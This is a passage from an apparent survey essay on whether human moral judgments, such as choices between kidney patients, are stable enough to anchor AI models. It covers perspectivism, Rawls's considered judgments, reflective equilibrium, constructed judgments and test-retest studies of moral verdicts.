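The three best systems all predicted individual annotators' answers and then combined the predictions into a distribution. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winner, which gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit, an average of about 16 for irony and 35 for question pairs. It predicted 71.1% of individual irony labels correctly, compared with 68.4% for always choosing the most common label. The gain was larger for sarcasm, where the average error fell from 24% of the rating scale to 16%.

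Sorensen and Choi also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When they gave the model only one earlier answer from each annotator, its average error on the question pairs rose from 12% of the scale to 22%. Removing demographic details such as age and gender hardly changed the results on any dataset. On these tasks, a person's previous answers predicted their next answer much better than their demographic group did.

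All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict new people. A developer using such a model with fresh judgments would probably have to go back to the same annotators, or first collect a set of answers from each new one.

### Public opinion as a test of moral judgment

Testing models against label distributions can reveal differences that testing against majority labels would miss. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, compared models with human labels on 300 TikTok posts. A medium-sized and a large version of Google's Gemma 3 did equally well on whether a post was political, which annotators mostly agreed on. Annotators agreed less on whether a post was intolerant, and there the medium-sized model came much closer to the shares of human answers, with a mean squared error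 of 0.17 compared with 0.31 for the large one. But in another model family, Qwen 2.5-VL, the largest version did best on two of the three contested questions.

Matching the human split would show that a model can predict what people think, but not that its own moral judgment is good, because the patient whom 60% of people favour may not be the one who should get the kidney. Lourie and colleagues study how to predict a community's moral judgments, but leave people to decide which norms to build into AI systems.

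Aroyo and Welty's theory of truth would close this gap, but they developed it for interpreting data such as text and images. Applied to ethics, it would imply that a community cannot be wrong about a practice that nearly all its members accept. Without that assumption, a label distribution can anchor a model's predictions of opinion but not its verdicts. If a model moves from 60% to 80% for A, its match with public opinion gets worse whether it has found a good argument or has drifted.

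Perspectivists have raised similar concerns. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that work in this tradition often leaves its moral assumptions unstated, including whether a question has a correct answer, whose views should count and whether all views should have equal weight. They want developers to make these choices openly, on a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven". For kidney allocation, a developer might rely on doctors to estimate the years of life gained and on the public to judge how much having a dependent should matter.

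Developers must also decide which answers are acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators could reasonably label "bird" or "painting" but not "cat". It is harder to draw such a line for moral questions, and keeping every answer is also a choice about where to draw it.

The measured share also depends on who answers. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another favour A. A sample with equal numbers from each would give 55%, while one with four times as many from the first group would give 70%. Adding more raters in the same proportions would make either figure more precise but wouldn't show which mix is right. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a common source of annotators, are disproportionately young and white. They recommend recruiting a representative sample of the people whose views the data should reflect,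 and limiting how many items each person labels.

### Instability hidden in the split

A model trained on one answer per person would learn the same even split from people who firmly disagree as from people who answer at random. A perspectivist may reply that the difference between these groups doesn't matter if the aim is to predict how the next group will answer. But it does matter if the split is supposed to represent people's opinions, because people who answer at random have no opinion on the case.

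Annotator-specific models can identify some lasting differences between people, but measuring the instability in the remaining variation still requires repeated answers from the same people. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem and ask when it is possible at all.

Perspectivists also need a way to remove careless raters without removing unusual opinions. Aroyo and Welty flag workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at finding low-quality workers, but this rule could also exclude a careful person with a rare moval view. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers, and also point to control questions with clear answers. Repeating contested cases could remove people who are undecided,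 leaving a group that looks more firmly divided than the public is. Repeating settled cases would be safer, since a careful rater should answer them the same way each time, whatever they think about the contested ones.

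## The view that only stable judgments count as moral evidence

Perspectivists keep divided answers because the disagreement is information about people, but someone who wants to know which patient *should* get the kidney may have reason to set those answers aside. Philosophers often test a moral principle against judgments about particular cases, much as scientists test a theory against observations, and judgments that change from week to week are poor evidence for such a test. On this view, a developer should anchor a model on cases where people's judgments are stable and use principles to work out the rest.

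### Rawls's conditions

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls looked for a reasonable method of deciding between competing interests. The method starts from the verdicts of competent judges, meaning people of ordinary intelligence who know the relevant facts, keep an open mind and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. Rawls then keeps only their "considered judgments", which have to meet seven conditions:

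1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from the verdict.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. The judgment is stable, which means that competent judges have given the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
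7. The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, since such a verdict could not be an honest test of that principle.

The evenly split kidney pair fails Rawls's sixth condition. He gives two examples of failure. In one, judges decide one way one day and the opposite way the next. In the other, a third of them decide one way, a third decide the opposite way, and the rest say they don't know. The condition therefore covers both instability and disagreement, so a 53–47 split would disqualify the verdicts even if no participant would ever change their answer. Taken literally, the third condition excludes all hypothetical cases, including the pair on which 99.7% of answers agreed, so a developer who applies Rawls's conditions to survey answers has to relax it.

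*A Theory of Justice* (1971) is less strict. Rawls sets aside judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, read the book as accepting a judgment if the person is fairly confident of it or can maintain it for some time. The conditions they list do not include agreement from other people, so a partisan's firm judgments would qualify.

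Rawls prefers cases that are not especially difficult, while active selection by the nearest-to-50% rule favors difficult ones. In the pool of 1,000 cases with a single rater, the rule of re-asking wherever the model and the stored answer differed selected 23 cases, 14 of which were contested. A developer who applied Rawls's 1951 conditions to the new judgments would discard most of what they had paid for.

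### From judgments to principles

Rawls next looks for principles that give the same verdicts as the considered judgments in each case. When a principle and a judgment conflict, a person may revise either one, and these revisions move them towards reflective equilibrium.

Suppose someone thinks a kidney should go to whoever would gain the most years of life, but is also sure that a parent of three young children should come before a patient with no dependents who would gain one year more. They can revise the principle to take dependents into account or give up the judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a "wide" version of this method, favoured by Rawls, in which people must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

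*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this version to language models and treats judgments, principles and the interpretation of background theories as open to revision. But training a model to be consistent is not enough to put it in reflective equilibrium. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) points out that optimization works toward an objective someone has already specified, whereas a person seeking equilibrium reconsiders the principles and judgments themselves.

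### The argument from incompatible judgments

Hesitation and instability might seem like minor faults in a judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, argue that instability is a serious one:

1. A person judges an act right on one occasion and wrong on another, although the act and the circumstances are the same.
2. The two judgments are incompatible, so at least one of them is incorrect.
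3. The person has no independent way to tell which one is correct.
4. The person therefore cannot determine which judgment to trust, if either.

Defenders of this view compare reversing a verdict to a disagreement between two equally competent people. Many philosophers think that neither person should trust a judgment the other rejects. Someone who reverses a verdict disagrees with their earlier self, and can hardly dismiss either self as less competent.

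Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong apply the argument to a case where many patients need a ventilator and only one is available, much like the kidney case. If people are likely to give an incompatible verdict a few days later, with no new information, it is hard to see why they should trust the verdict they give today.

The argument doesn't apply to people who change their minds for a reason. A new fact or a good objection is a reason to prefer the later judgment, and evidence that the person was drunk when making one judgment is a reason to prefer the one made on the other occasion. But in the researchers' own study, participants reversed about one verdict in seven within roughly a week, and reasons seemed to explain few of the changes.

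The second step also assumes that each answer states what ought to happen. Participants in the kidney study had to pick one patient, so someone who thought the two had equal claims could switch between them without contradiction. To use this argument, a developer would have to let people answer that neither patient has the stronger claim.

### Two rules that fit the same settled case

If unstable judgments are untrustworthy, a developer can still try to find principles that fit the settled cases and apply them to the contested ones. Edward (2022), in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, gives a reason to expect this to work. Any general principle that explains why it was wrong for Jack to murder Sally, David and John-Peter will also imply that it was wrong to murder Annette and Jane, so nothing is lost by leaving out the last two judgments when testing principles.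 Edward is defending the exclusion of judgments bound up with a person's own interests, but the same reasoning could justify excluding hesitant ones.

This view works less well when a case depends on how much one consideration weighs against another. For example, two rules for allocating kidneys might both give a patient one point for each year of life gained, but one adds 5 points for each dependent and the other adds 12.

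| Choice | 5 points per dependent | 12 points per dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years and 2 dependents, or 5 years and none | 30 to 5, first patient | 44 to 5, first patient |
| 10 years and 1 dependent, or 20 years and none | 15 to 20, second patient | 22 to 20, first patient |

Both rules fit the settled choice in the top row, but they give opposite verdicts on the choice in the bottom row. If *w* is the number of points per dependent, the top row requires only that 20 + 2*w* be greater than 5, which is true of any rule that counts dependents in a patient's favour. The verdict on the bottom row depends on whether *w* is above 10, which the settled choice does not determine.

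More settled cases would help up to a point. If nearly everyone prefers a patient who would gain 20 years to one who would gain 5 and has a dependent, *w* must be below 15. If nearly everyone also prefers a patient who would gain 7 years and has a dependent to one who would gain 10 and has none, *w* must be above 3. Both rules still fit these judgments. To learn whether *w* is above or below 10, the developer needs cases in which a weight above 10 favors one patient and a weight below 10 favors the other. If people's own weights are near 10, these cases will be close calls for them, and Boerstler and colleagues found that close calls produce the least stable answers. So the judgments needed to determine the weight are likely to be ones that Rawls's conditions exclude.

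This gap matters for testing a model as well as training it. If a model's weight for a dependent moved from 5 to 12 while the model revised itself, its verdict in the bottom row would reverse. It would still agree with every settled judgment in the example, so a test on settled cases would not detect the change.

Rawls's method offers other ways to close the gap. One of his tests of a principle is whether it can resolve existing disagreements in a way that nearly all competent judges accept after criticism and discussion. A developer could show people both rules, explain what each would mean for a range of patients, and ask which one they accept on reflection. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could assist with this reflection by comparing principles and generating counterexamples. People would then consider contested cases when assessing a principle, instead of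 using them as the raw data for it.

People may also hold firm judgments at a more general level. Someone who is unsure about the two patients may be certain that having children should never affect medical priority. That sets *w* to 0 and gives the kidney to the patient who would gain 20 years. But other people will be just as certain of the opposite. An argument for a particular weight also needs independent support. The philosopher Norman Daniels requires background theories to have some support beyond the judgments they are meant to justify. If the only reason to choose 12 is that it gives the kidney to the parent, the rule gives no further support to that verdict.

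Rawls accepted that even one person might reach more than one equilibrium, so principles may leave some cases open. In the 1951 paper, he recommends an impartial method, such as drawing the highest card, when people have equally strong claims to something indivisible. But a tie is different from doubt about how much weight each claim deserves. Each kidney rule gives one patient a stronger claim, but the two rules favor different patients.

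### Stable judgments that are wrong

Stable judgments may also be mistaken. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who judges, calmly and confidently, that morality requires people to kill at random now and then. This judgment could meet the conditions in *A Theory of Justice*. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that it would be very unlikely to survive wide reflective equilibrium, because there are many good arguments against it and hardly any for it. This defence of the method is plausible, but it depends entirely on those arguments, regardless of how stable the original judgment was.

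Confidence has a similar limitation. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the research, cites Jennifer Wright's finding that confident judgments were less vulnerable to order effects, which suggests that confidence is a sign of stability. But it also cites work by Asher Koriat suggesting that people are more confident in answers that others widely share, whether or not those answers are right. People were highly confident in popular myths, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

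Confident majorities have also been wrong about morality. Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote an example from the philosopher Sem de Maagt. When most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who disagreed might well have been hesitant. Filtering for confidence would have kept the majority's judgment and removed the dissent, and a model anchored on the settled cases of that time would have learned the prejudice. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents the moral model Delphi, raises the same concern about the people who label data today, since a model that generalises from their judgments can pick up their shared prejudices.

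Rawls answers that principles can overturn considered judgments. People often blame someone for traits that person could not have avoided. Many withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a rule they find reasonable. In his later work, Rawls calls some convictions fixed points, such as Lincoln's view that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong, but he regards even these as provisional.

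This answer makes the method more credible, but it also makes settled judgments a weaker anchor for a model. If a good principle can justify rejecting a settled judgment, a model that departs from such judgments may have drifted or may have found a mistake in them. The developer would have to examine the model's reasons to tell which.

### Unstable judgments as weak evidence

Rechnitzer and Schmidt would include hesitant judgments but give them less weight. They point out that several weak commitments can together outweigh a strong one. Suppose a judgment's stability equalled its chance of being correct. A judgment with 99% stability would then give odds of 99 to 1 in favour of its verdict, and one with 86% stability would give odds of about 6 to 1. Three independent judgments with 86% stability, all supporting the same conclusion, would give combined odds of about 230 to 1, so a developer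 who accepted only the 99% judgment would discard the stronger evidence.

There is no agreement on how unreliable a moral judgment can be and still count as evidence. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) reviewed experiments that changed the wording or order of moral cases. Where such a change had an effect, it altered about 20% of people's judgments on average. Demaree-Cotton suggests that 80% reliability is good enough for initial justification, which later evidence can defeat. But a judgment that survives rewording may still be wrong, so the 80% figure measures consistency and doesn't set a minimum for accuracy.

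Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong respond that the required reliability depends on how bad a mistake would be, just as an airplane needs to be more reliable than a skateboard. Kidney allocation needs reliability closer to an airplane's. Their point is a reason not to let one unstable answer decide who gets a kidney, but a weaker reason not to combine many such answers.

To illustrate the case for combining unstable judgments, the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg uses the example of litmus strips that show the right colour only 51% of the time. With enough strips, a chemist can still identify an acid almost for certain, although it would take roughly 6,800 for the majority to be right 95% of the time. This works only if the strips err independently and each is right more often than wrong. Repeated answers from one person can reveal which way that person leans, but if the lean comes from a prejudice,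 more answers will only repeat it. Asking many people removes individual prejudices but leaves the ones they share. Developers also can't test raters the way a chemist can test strips on a known acid, because they have no contested case with a known answer.

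## The view that people form their judgment while answering

The fourth view is that people often work out a judgment while they answer, using whatever comes to mind at that moment. Psychologists call the result a constructed judgment. For example, a person asked to choose between two kidney patients may have had no opinion about them beforehand. If this view is right, an unstable answer mostly reflects which reasons the person happened to think of, and a developer who wants a better anchor should help people form a judgment before recording one.

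### From non-attitudes to considerations

The idea comes from research on political surveys. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans about relations with Russia and about government services. Only about half gave the same answer to a question both times, and chance alone would have produced about 30%. To explain such reversals, Converse (1964) had already argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that many people have no meaningful beliefs, even about issues that political elites have fought over for years, and that they politely pick an answer almost at random. He called these answers "non-attitudes", a term that the biographical article *Philip Converse* traces to a 1970 essay.

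Critics replied, in line with the measurement view, that people's true attitudes are stable and that vague survey questions measure them badly. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reexamined surveys from 1956 to 1960 and rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because people who have a true attitude can still give different answers over time.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, think both sides are wrong. They define a consideration as a reason for favouring one side of an issue, and they make three assumptions:

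1. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
2. People answer by averaging the considerations that are on their mind at that moment.
3. Chance partly decides which considerations come to mind, and people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently.

One survey respondent, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher had real opinions both times, rather than non-attitudes, and neither answer was a mistake that a clearer question would have prevented.

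### How slowly more thought steadies an answer

Suppose that 60% of the considerations a person could recall favour patient A. The person recalls an odd number of them at random and chooses the patient favoured by most of those recalled. The formula for the majority of repeated answers also applies to recalled considerations. The table shows the chance that people with different mixes of considerations choose A.

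| Considerations that favour A | 1 recalled | 3 recalled | 9 recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

More thought makes people's answers more stable when their considerations clearly favor one side, but it helps slowly when the considerations are closely balanced. Someone whose considerations favor A 60–40 would have to recall 29 considerations to choose A 86% of the time, which is the average stability on the evenly split kidney pair. For someone with an even mix, more thought would not increase stability at all.

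Under these assumptions, recalling three considerations once makes the verdict more stable by as much as asking for three quick answers does. We therefore can't decide between this view and the measurement view from the pattern of answers alone, and evidence about people's reasons is more useful.

Zaller and Feldman collected such evidence in 1987 by interviewing 457 people about jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. They interviewed 360 of them again a month later. Half the sample answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half first described what came to mind about each side and then answered. About three quarters of people in this "stop-and-think" half showed some sign of being torn.

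People whose reasons were evenly balanced gave the same answer in both interviews 50% to 63% of the time, depending on the issue and the form of the interview. People whose reasons all favored the same side did so 73% to 96% of the time. This is roughly what the model predicts, though the evenly balanced groups had only 7 to 16 people each.

The balance of reasons predicted instability when Zaller and Feldman combined both interviews, but conflict within a single interview barely predicted it. Like the teacher, people seemed to adopt one way of looking at an issue and then think mainly of reasons that fitted it. Nine considerations recalled in one sitting are therefore not nine independent draws, and thinking longer on a single occasion probably steadies an answer less than the table suggests. Zaller and Feldman had concluded in an earlier paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*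 (1987), that people mostly answer from a single dominant consideration, which corresponds to the first column.

### Preferences that settle with experience

People may construct an answer the first time they meet a kind of choice and rely on a settled preference later. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tested this with 84 students and a set of unpleasant noises, chosen because nobody would have an existing preference among them. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points a student earned for listening. Some students began with 20 hard choices, in which each noise was better in some way. Others began with 20 easy choices, in which one noise matched the other in two respects and was better in the third. The rest made no choices at first and read about the noises, either with or without hearing them.

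Everyone next made 45 choices between new noises, then rated each noise. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a student had chosen the noise they later rated lower. These mismatches became less frequent over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the hard choices had already helped those students settle their preferences, but the total number of mismatches did not differ significantly between the groups. They found clearer evidence that students who had started with easy choices were more confident in their later choices than students who had started with hard ones, though they were no more consistent.

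In another of their experiments, 39 students made 12 choices among microwave ovens, and the share of choices that didn't match their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Part of this fall could be because the later choices were closer in time to the ratings, so they would match better even if preferences only drifted.

If moral judgments work the same way, practice on settled cases could make raters more confident without making them steadier on contested ones. This would be a problem for a developer who followed Rawls and kept only confident judgments. It is also unclear how long a constructed preference lasts. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one experiment in which such preferences lasted for years and another in which they faded within minutes.

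### People who defend answers they did not give

If people know their own opinions, they should notice when someone changes their answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this with a conjuring trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. A slip of paper then came away from the questionnaire, exposing reversed versions of two statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

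The experimenters asked participants to read these statements aloud and explain their ratings. Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, and 69% left at least one uncorrected. 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view in at least one explanation. Failing to notice such a switch is called choice blindness.

People with stronger views on a statement noticed reversals more often, but they still missed 31% of them a few minutes after choosing 1 or 9.

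Hall and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the original statements again, so the experiment does not measure how stable their judgments were. Some participants may have trusted the page over their memory and then found reasons for what it seemed to show. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half of Swedes have no real views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. The experiment is stronger evidence that a fluent argument for a verdict does not show that the person reached the verdict that way, or even gave it. It also weakens Zaller and Feldman's evidence from people who explained their answers afterwards, since some of them may have thought of their reasons only after choosing.

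Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with the kind of work that AI developers pay for. Fifty annotators each picked the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. After four of each person's choices, the next page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why they had picked it. The annotators failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

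The explanations make this result less striking. Only 21% of them drew on the content of the swapped response, while 34.5% still described the response the annotator had originally picked and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Many annotators had kept some trace of their first judgment but didn't notice, or didn't mention, that the page contradicted it. The responses were also short texts on unfamiliar subjects, and annotators could no longer see the two side by side. A moral case that someone cares about might be easier to remember.

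The 91% figure is not an error rate for labels, because in ordinary annotation the system stores the first choice and nobody swaps it afterwards. Wu would have had to present the same pair again to learn whether that choice was stable, and leaves this to future work.

### When the way of asking reverses the verdict

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from moral cases. Its six studies, with 719 participants in total, compared directly killing one person to save many others with indirectly causing one death to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two side by side.

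The task also affected people's judgments. They favoured the direct killing more often in a matching task than when they chose between the acts or rated them. In matching tasks, people typically supply a number that would make two options equal, which may draw attention to how many lives each act saves. Landy and colleagues also found these reversals when the same people did both tasks, so differences between groups of participants cannot explain the reversals. They conclude that people construct at least some moral judgments in the moment.

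One explanation, from the considerations model, is that people struggle to weigh "saves many" without a "saves few" to compare it with, while killing someone directly seems bad without any comparison. A developer who asked people to rate the acts one at a time could therefore get the opposite ranking from one who showed the acts in pairs. Averaging more answers within either format would not remove the difference.

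These reversals show that a verdict can depend on the format of the question, but people might still answer consistently within each format. The kidney studies always present two patients together, so they don't test whether people would rank the patients differently after rating each one alone.

### Helping people reach a judgment

On this view, the developer should address unstable answers by improving how people reach them. It could ask people for reasons on both sides, let them discuss the case, give them practice, and allow them to remain undecided.

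Asking people for reasons is easy, but Zaller and Feldman's results show no sign that thinking first makes answers steadier. People who had to stop and think before answering offered more considerations than those who explained themselves afterwards, about 3.7 per question compared with 2.9. Yet averaged over the groups that Zaller and Feldman report, 74% to 82% of them gave the same answer a month later, depending on the issue, compared with 79% to 87% of those who explained themselves afterwards. Coding errors were more common in the stop-and-think group, which may account for the gap. Stopping to think may also have brought out a conflict that a quick answer would have hidden.

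In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) choose a remedy based on whether raters are unsure or disagree with each other. To tell these apart, they have each rater mark a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point. Wide ranges indicate uncertainty, and narrow ranges in different places indicate disagreement. On a scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B", a rater who thought two kidney patients had equal claims could mark a narrow range in the middle, while one who had no idea could mark nearly the whole scale. One answer could therefore separate indifference from uncertainty, which might otherwise take hundreds of repeated two-way choices.

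When raters are unsure about an item, Chen and Zhang add context, such as the message to which a comment replied. When raters disagree, a new group discusses the item online and writes a guideline for similar items. Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 word pairs rated for similarity and 50 online comments rated for toxicity. For the 10% of items with the widest ranges, context reduced the width by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. For the 10% with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments.

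A tenth of the 50 items is only five, and choosing the most extreme ones exaggerates the improvement, as it did with the re-rated Estonian texts. Adding context to every item also increased disagreement, by 2% for the word pairs and 4% for the comments, so more information can evidently give people new things to disagree about.

Practice also has mixed effects. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled conversations in which someone tried to influence a teenager, choosing from 20 techniques such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again. They became faster and more confident, but on average they kept only 65% of their earlier labels for each technique. Agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

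Markiewicz and colleagues see signs of growing competence, especially among psychologists and communication experts, who wrote fuller descriptions the second time. Language models also predicted the labels on the other conversations slightly better when shown the later labels rather than the earlier ones. But the same annotators had produced those test labels, and the study had no comparison group without practice. People can also learn to recognise flattery from definitions, but no definition determines how much a dependent should count in a kidney decision.

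An "undecided" option would spare people from inventing a verdict. Suppose someone recalls nine considerations and gives a verdict only when at least seven favour the same patient. If 60% of their considerations favour A, they will be undecided 74% of the time, but 90% of the verdicts they give will be for A, up from 73% when they have to choose. If 80% favour A, they will be undecided 26% of the time and will almost never choose B. The option therefore makes the recorded verdicts more consistent but leaves the developer with few verdicts on the most contested cases.

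An answer of "undecided" is useful because models can also learn to express indecision, as Dickerson and colleagues showed with choices about who should receive a kidney. If a model moved from "undecided" to a firm verdict for A, it would have departed from the human answers. That change would not be detectable if people had been forced to choose and a slight majority had picked A.

### Who designs the deliberation

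If people form judgments from what comes to mind, whoever runs the deliberation can influence the result by choosing what participants read and discuss. In Judgment Sieve, a few people write a guideline, and later raters receive it as part of their instructions. Some of the new agreement may therefore come from raters following the guideline rather than from a change in what they think.

The considerations model shows how large this influence could be. If people each recall three considerations, and 60% of these favour A on average, then 65% of people choose A. If everyone first reads an argument for B, and it takes one of the three places, people choose A only when both of their other considerations favour it. This happens 36% of the time, so one argument turns a 65% majority for A into a 64% majority for B. With nine considerations, the share choosing A would fall less, from 73% to 59%.

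The danger is greater if the model writes the arguments. Suppose a model changes its verdict from A to B, then writes the argument for B that people read before judging. Their answers will move towards B, and the developer may take this as evidence that the change was an improvement. But because the model influenced those answers, they would no longer be an independent reference.

A defender can reply that quick answers also depend on the designer's choices. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War survey in which 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers asked beforehand whether Russia should admit American reporters. Avoiding deliberation would not have made the answers neutral, because one of the two questions had to come first.

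Designers can also limit their influence on people's answers. Stop-and-think questions supply no arguments and only ask people what each side of the issue brings to mind. If people need arguments, they can read one for each side. In the example with three considerations, this would lower the share choosing A from 65% to 60%, and with nine, from 73% to 71%. These figures assume that the two arguments are equally persuasive, which is hard to guarantee when one author writes both. People other than the developer could write the arguments, and the model under test should not be involved in writing them.

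The developer could also have two teams design separate deliberations on the same cases and assign raters to them at random. If both groups of raters reached the same verdict on a case, that verdict would be less likely to be a product of either team's design. If they reached opposite verdicts, the developer would have no good reason to use either as an anchor.

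## How often people reverse themselves on contested cases, and why

Three research teams have measured how often people change their moral verdicts when nobody tries to influence them, by giving the same people the same cases several days apart. On the harder cases, participants typically contradicted an earlier verdict 10% to 20% of the time, and thinking or talking about the cases seems to explain few of the changes. How much a developer needs deliberation, repeated questions or other remedies depends on how often these reversals happen.

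### Three studies that repeated the question

Boerstler and colleagues showed participants 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They generated 46 of the pairs at random and used two as attention checks, in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life. The other six pairs appeared twice in every session, so participants who completed all ten sessions judged each of them 20 times.

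Among the 52 people who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, average response stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the three settled pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the three contested ones. In the researchers' smaller first study, with 19 people, stability was about 94% and 95% on two pairs where 92% of answers agreed, and 89.7% on a pair that split 59–41. Stability seems to fall gradually as agreement falls, with no sudden drop at the 75% line.

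Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which described each kidney patient by eight features and repeated six pairs of patients twice per session, over three to five sessions. They built the pairs to differ in difficulty. In one of the easiest, the first patient would gain five more years of life, but the second did better on the other seven features, including dependents, time on the waiting list and criminal record. In the hardest pairs, four features favoured each patient. On average, participants departed from their most frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the features conflicted more.

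Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save others. In one, poisonous gas is leaking towards five workers, and someone can press a switch to send it into a room with one worker. Participants rated whether the person should act, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with "neither" in the middle. They rated the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

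Between the first and second rounds, 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The share ranged from 8% on the most stable dilemma to 20% on the least stable. Between the second and third rounds, 12% of ratings crossed. The average correlation between a person's ratings in successive rounds rose from 0.66 to 0.74.

All three studies lost many participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people, analysed 288 after the second round and had 241 left after the third. Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410, of whom 1,227 passed every attention check, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. They analysed the 404.

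People who leave a study early may be less careful or less interested than those who stay, which would make the published reversal rates too low. Suppose the 404 departed from their usual answer to a pair 13% of the time, and the 823 attentive people who left would have done so 25% of the time. The average for the whole group would be 21%. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, mostly in the United States and Britain. Doctors who allocate kidneys might be more consistent, but none of the three studies tested them.

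### A test for firm disagreement

Two answers from each person are enough to tell whether a split reflects firm disagreement or wavering. Suppose a case splits 60–40 between A and B. If everyone is firm, each person's second answer matches the first 100% of the time. If everyone instead has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, a person's two answers match only when both are A or both are B, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. In that case, answers from two different people would match just as often.

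Most real groups will fall somewhere between these extremes. The share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people is

lasting share = (*S* − *D*) / (1 − *D*)

where *S* is how often two answers from the same person match and *D* is how often answers from two different people match. It is 0 if everyone wavers alike and 1 if everyone is firm. In the 60–40 case, a group whose members matched their own earlier answers 76% of the time would have a lasting share of one half.

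Boerstler and colleagues don't report *S*, but it can be calculated from the average and spread of participants' stability. The table is based on the assumption that everyone judged each pair 20 times.

| Contested pair | Two different people match | One person matches themselves | Lasting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 53–47 | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| Split 63–37 | 53% | 79% | 54% |
| Split 72–28 | 60% | 82% | 56% |

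A little over half of the variation on these pairs was lasting disagreement, and the rest was people departing from their own usual answers. Some participants gave fewer than 20 answers, but this makes little difference. With only ten answers each, lasting disagreement would still account for 57% of the variation on the evenly split pair.

The evenly split pair also rules out pure wavering. If every participant had chosen A with a 52.9% chance each time, average stability over 20 answers would have been about 59%, but the observed figure was 86.4%. The expected figure is higher than 52.9% because the measure always counts the larger side, and chance answers rarely split exactly as expected. A pure waverer would have had only about one chance in 1,700 of giving the same answer 18 or more times out of 20, yet Boerstler and colleagues count 30 people with at least that much stability on this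 pair. Their counts add up to 55 people instead of 52, but an error of three would not change the conclusion.

The 15 least stable people on this pair, all with stability below 80%, gave roughly two thirds of the answers that departed from a person's dominant one. This estimate uses the middle of each range in the reported counts. The least stable people probably differed from pair to pair, because only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs of patients.

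Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a similar pattern. Between the first two rounds, 46% of their participants reversed no verdicts, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and about 5% reversed more. If every participant had the same 14% chance of reversing each verdict, the figures would be about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. A careless minority could not have produced most of these reversals, so a developer who removed the least consistent raters would still have much of the noise.

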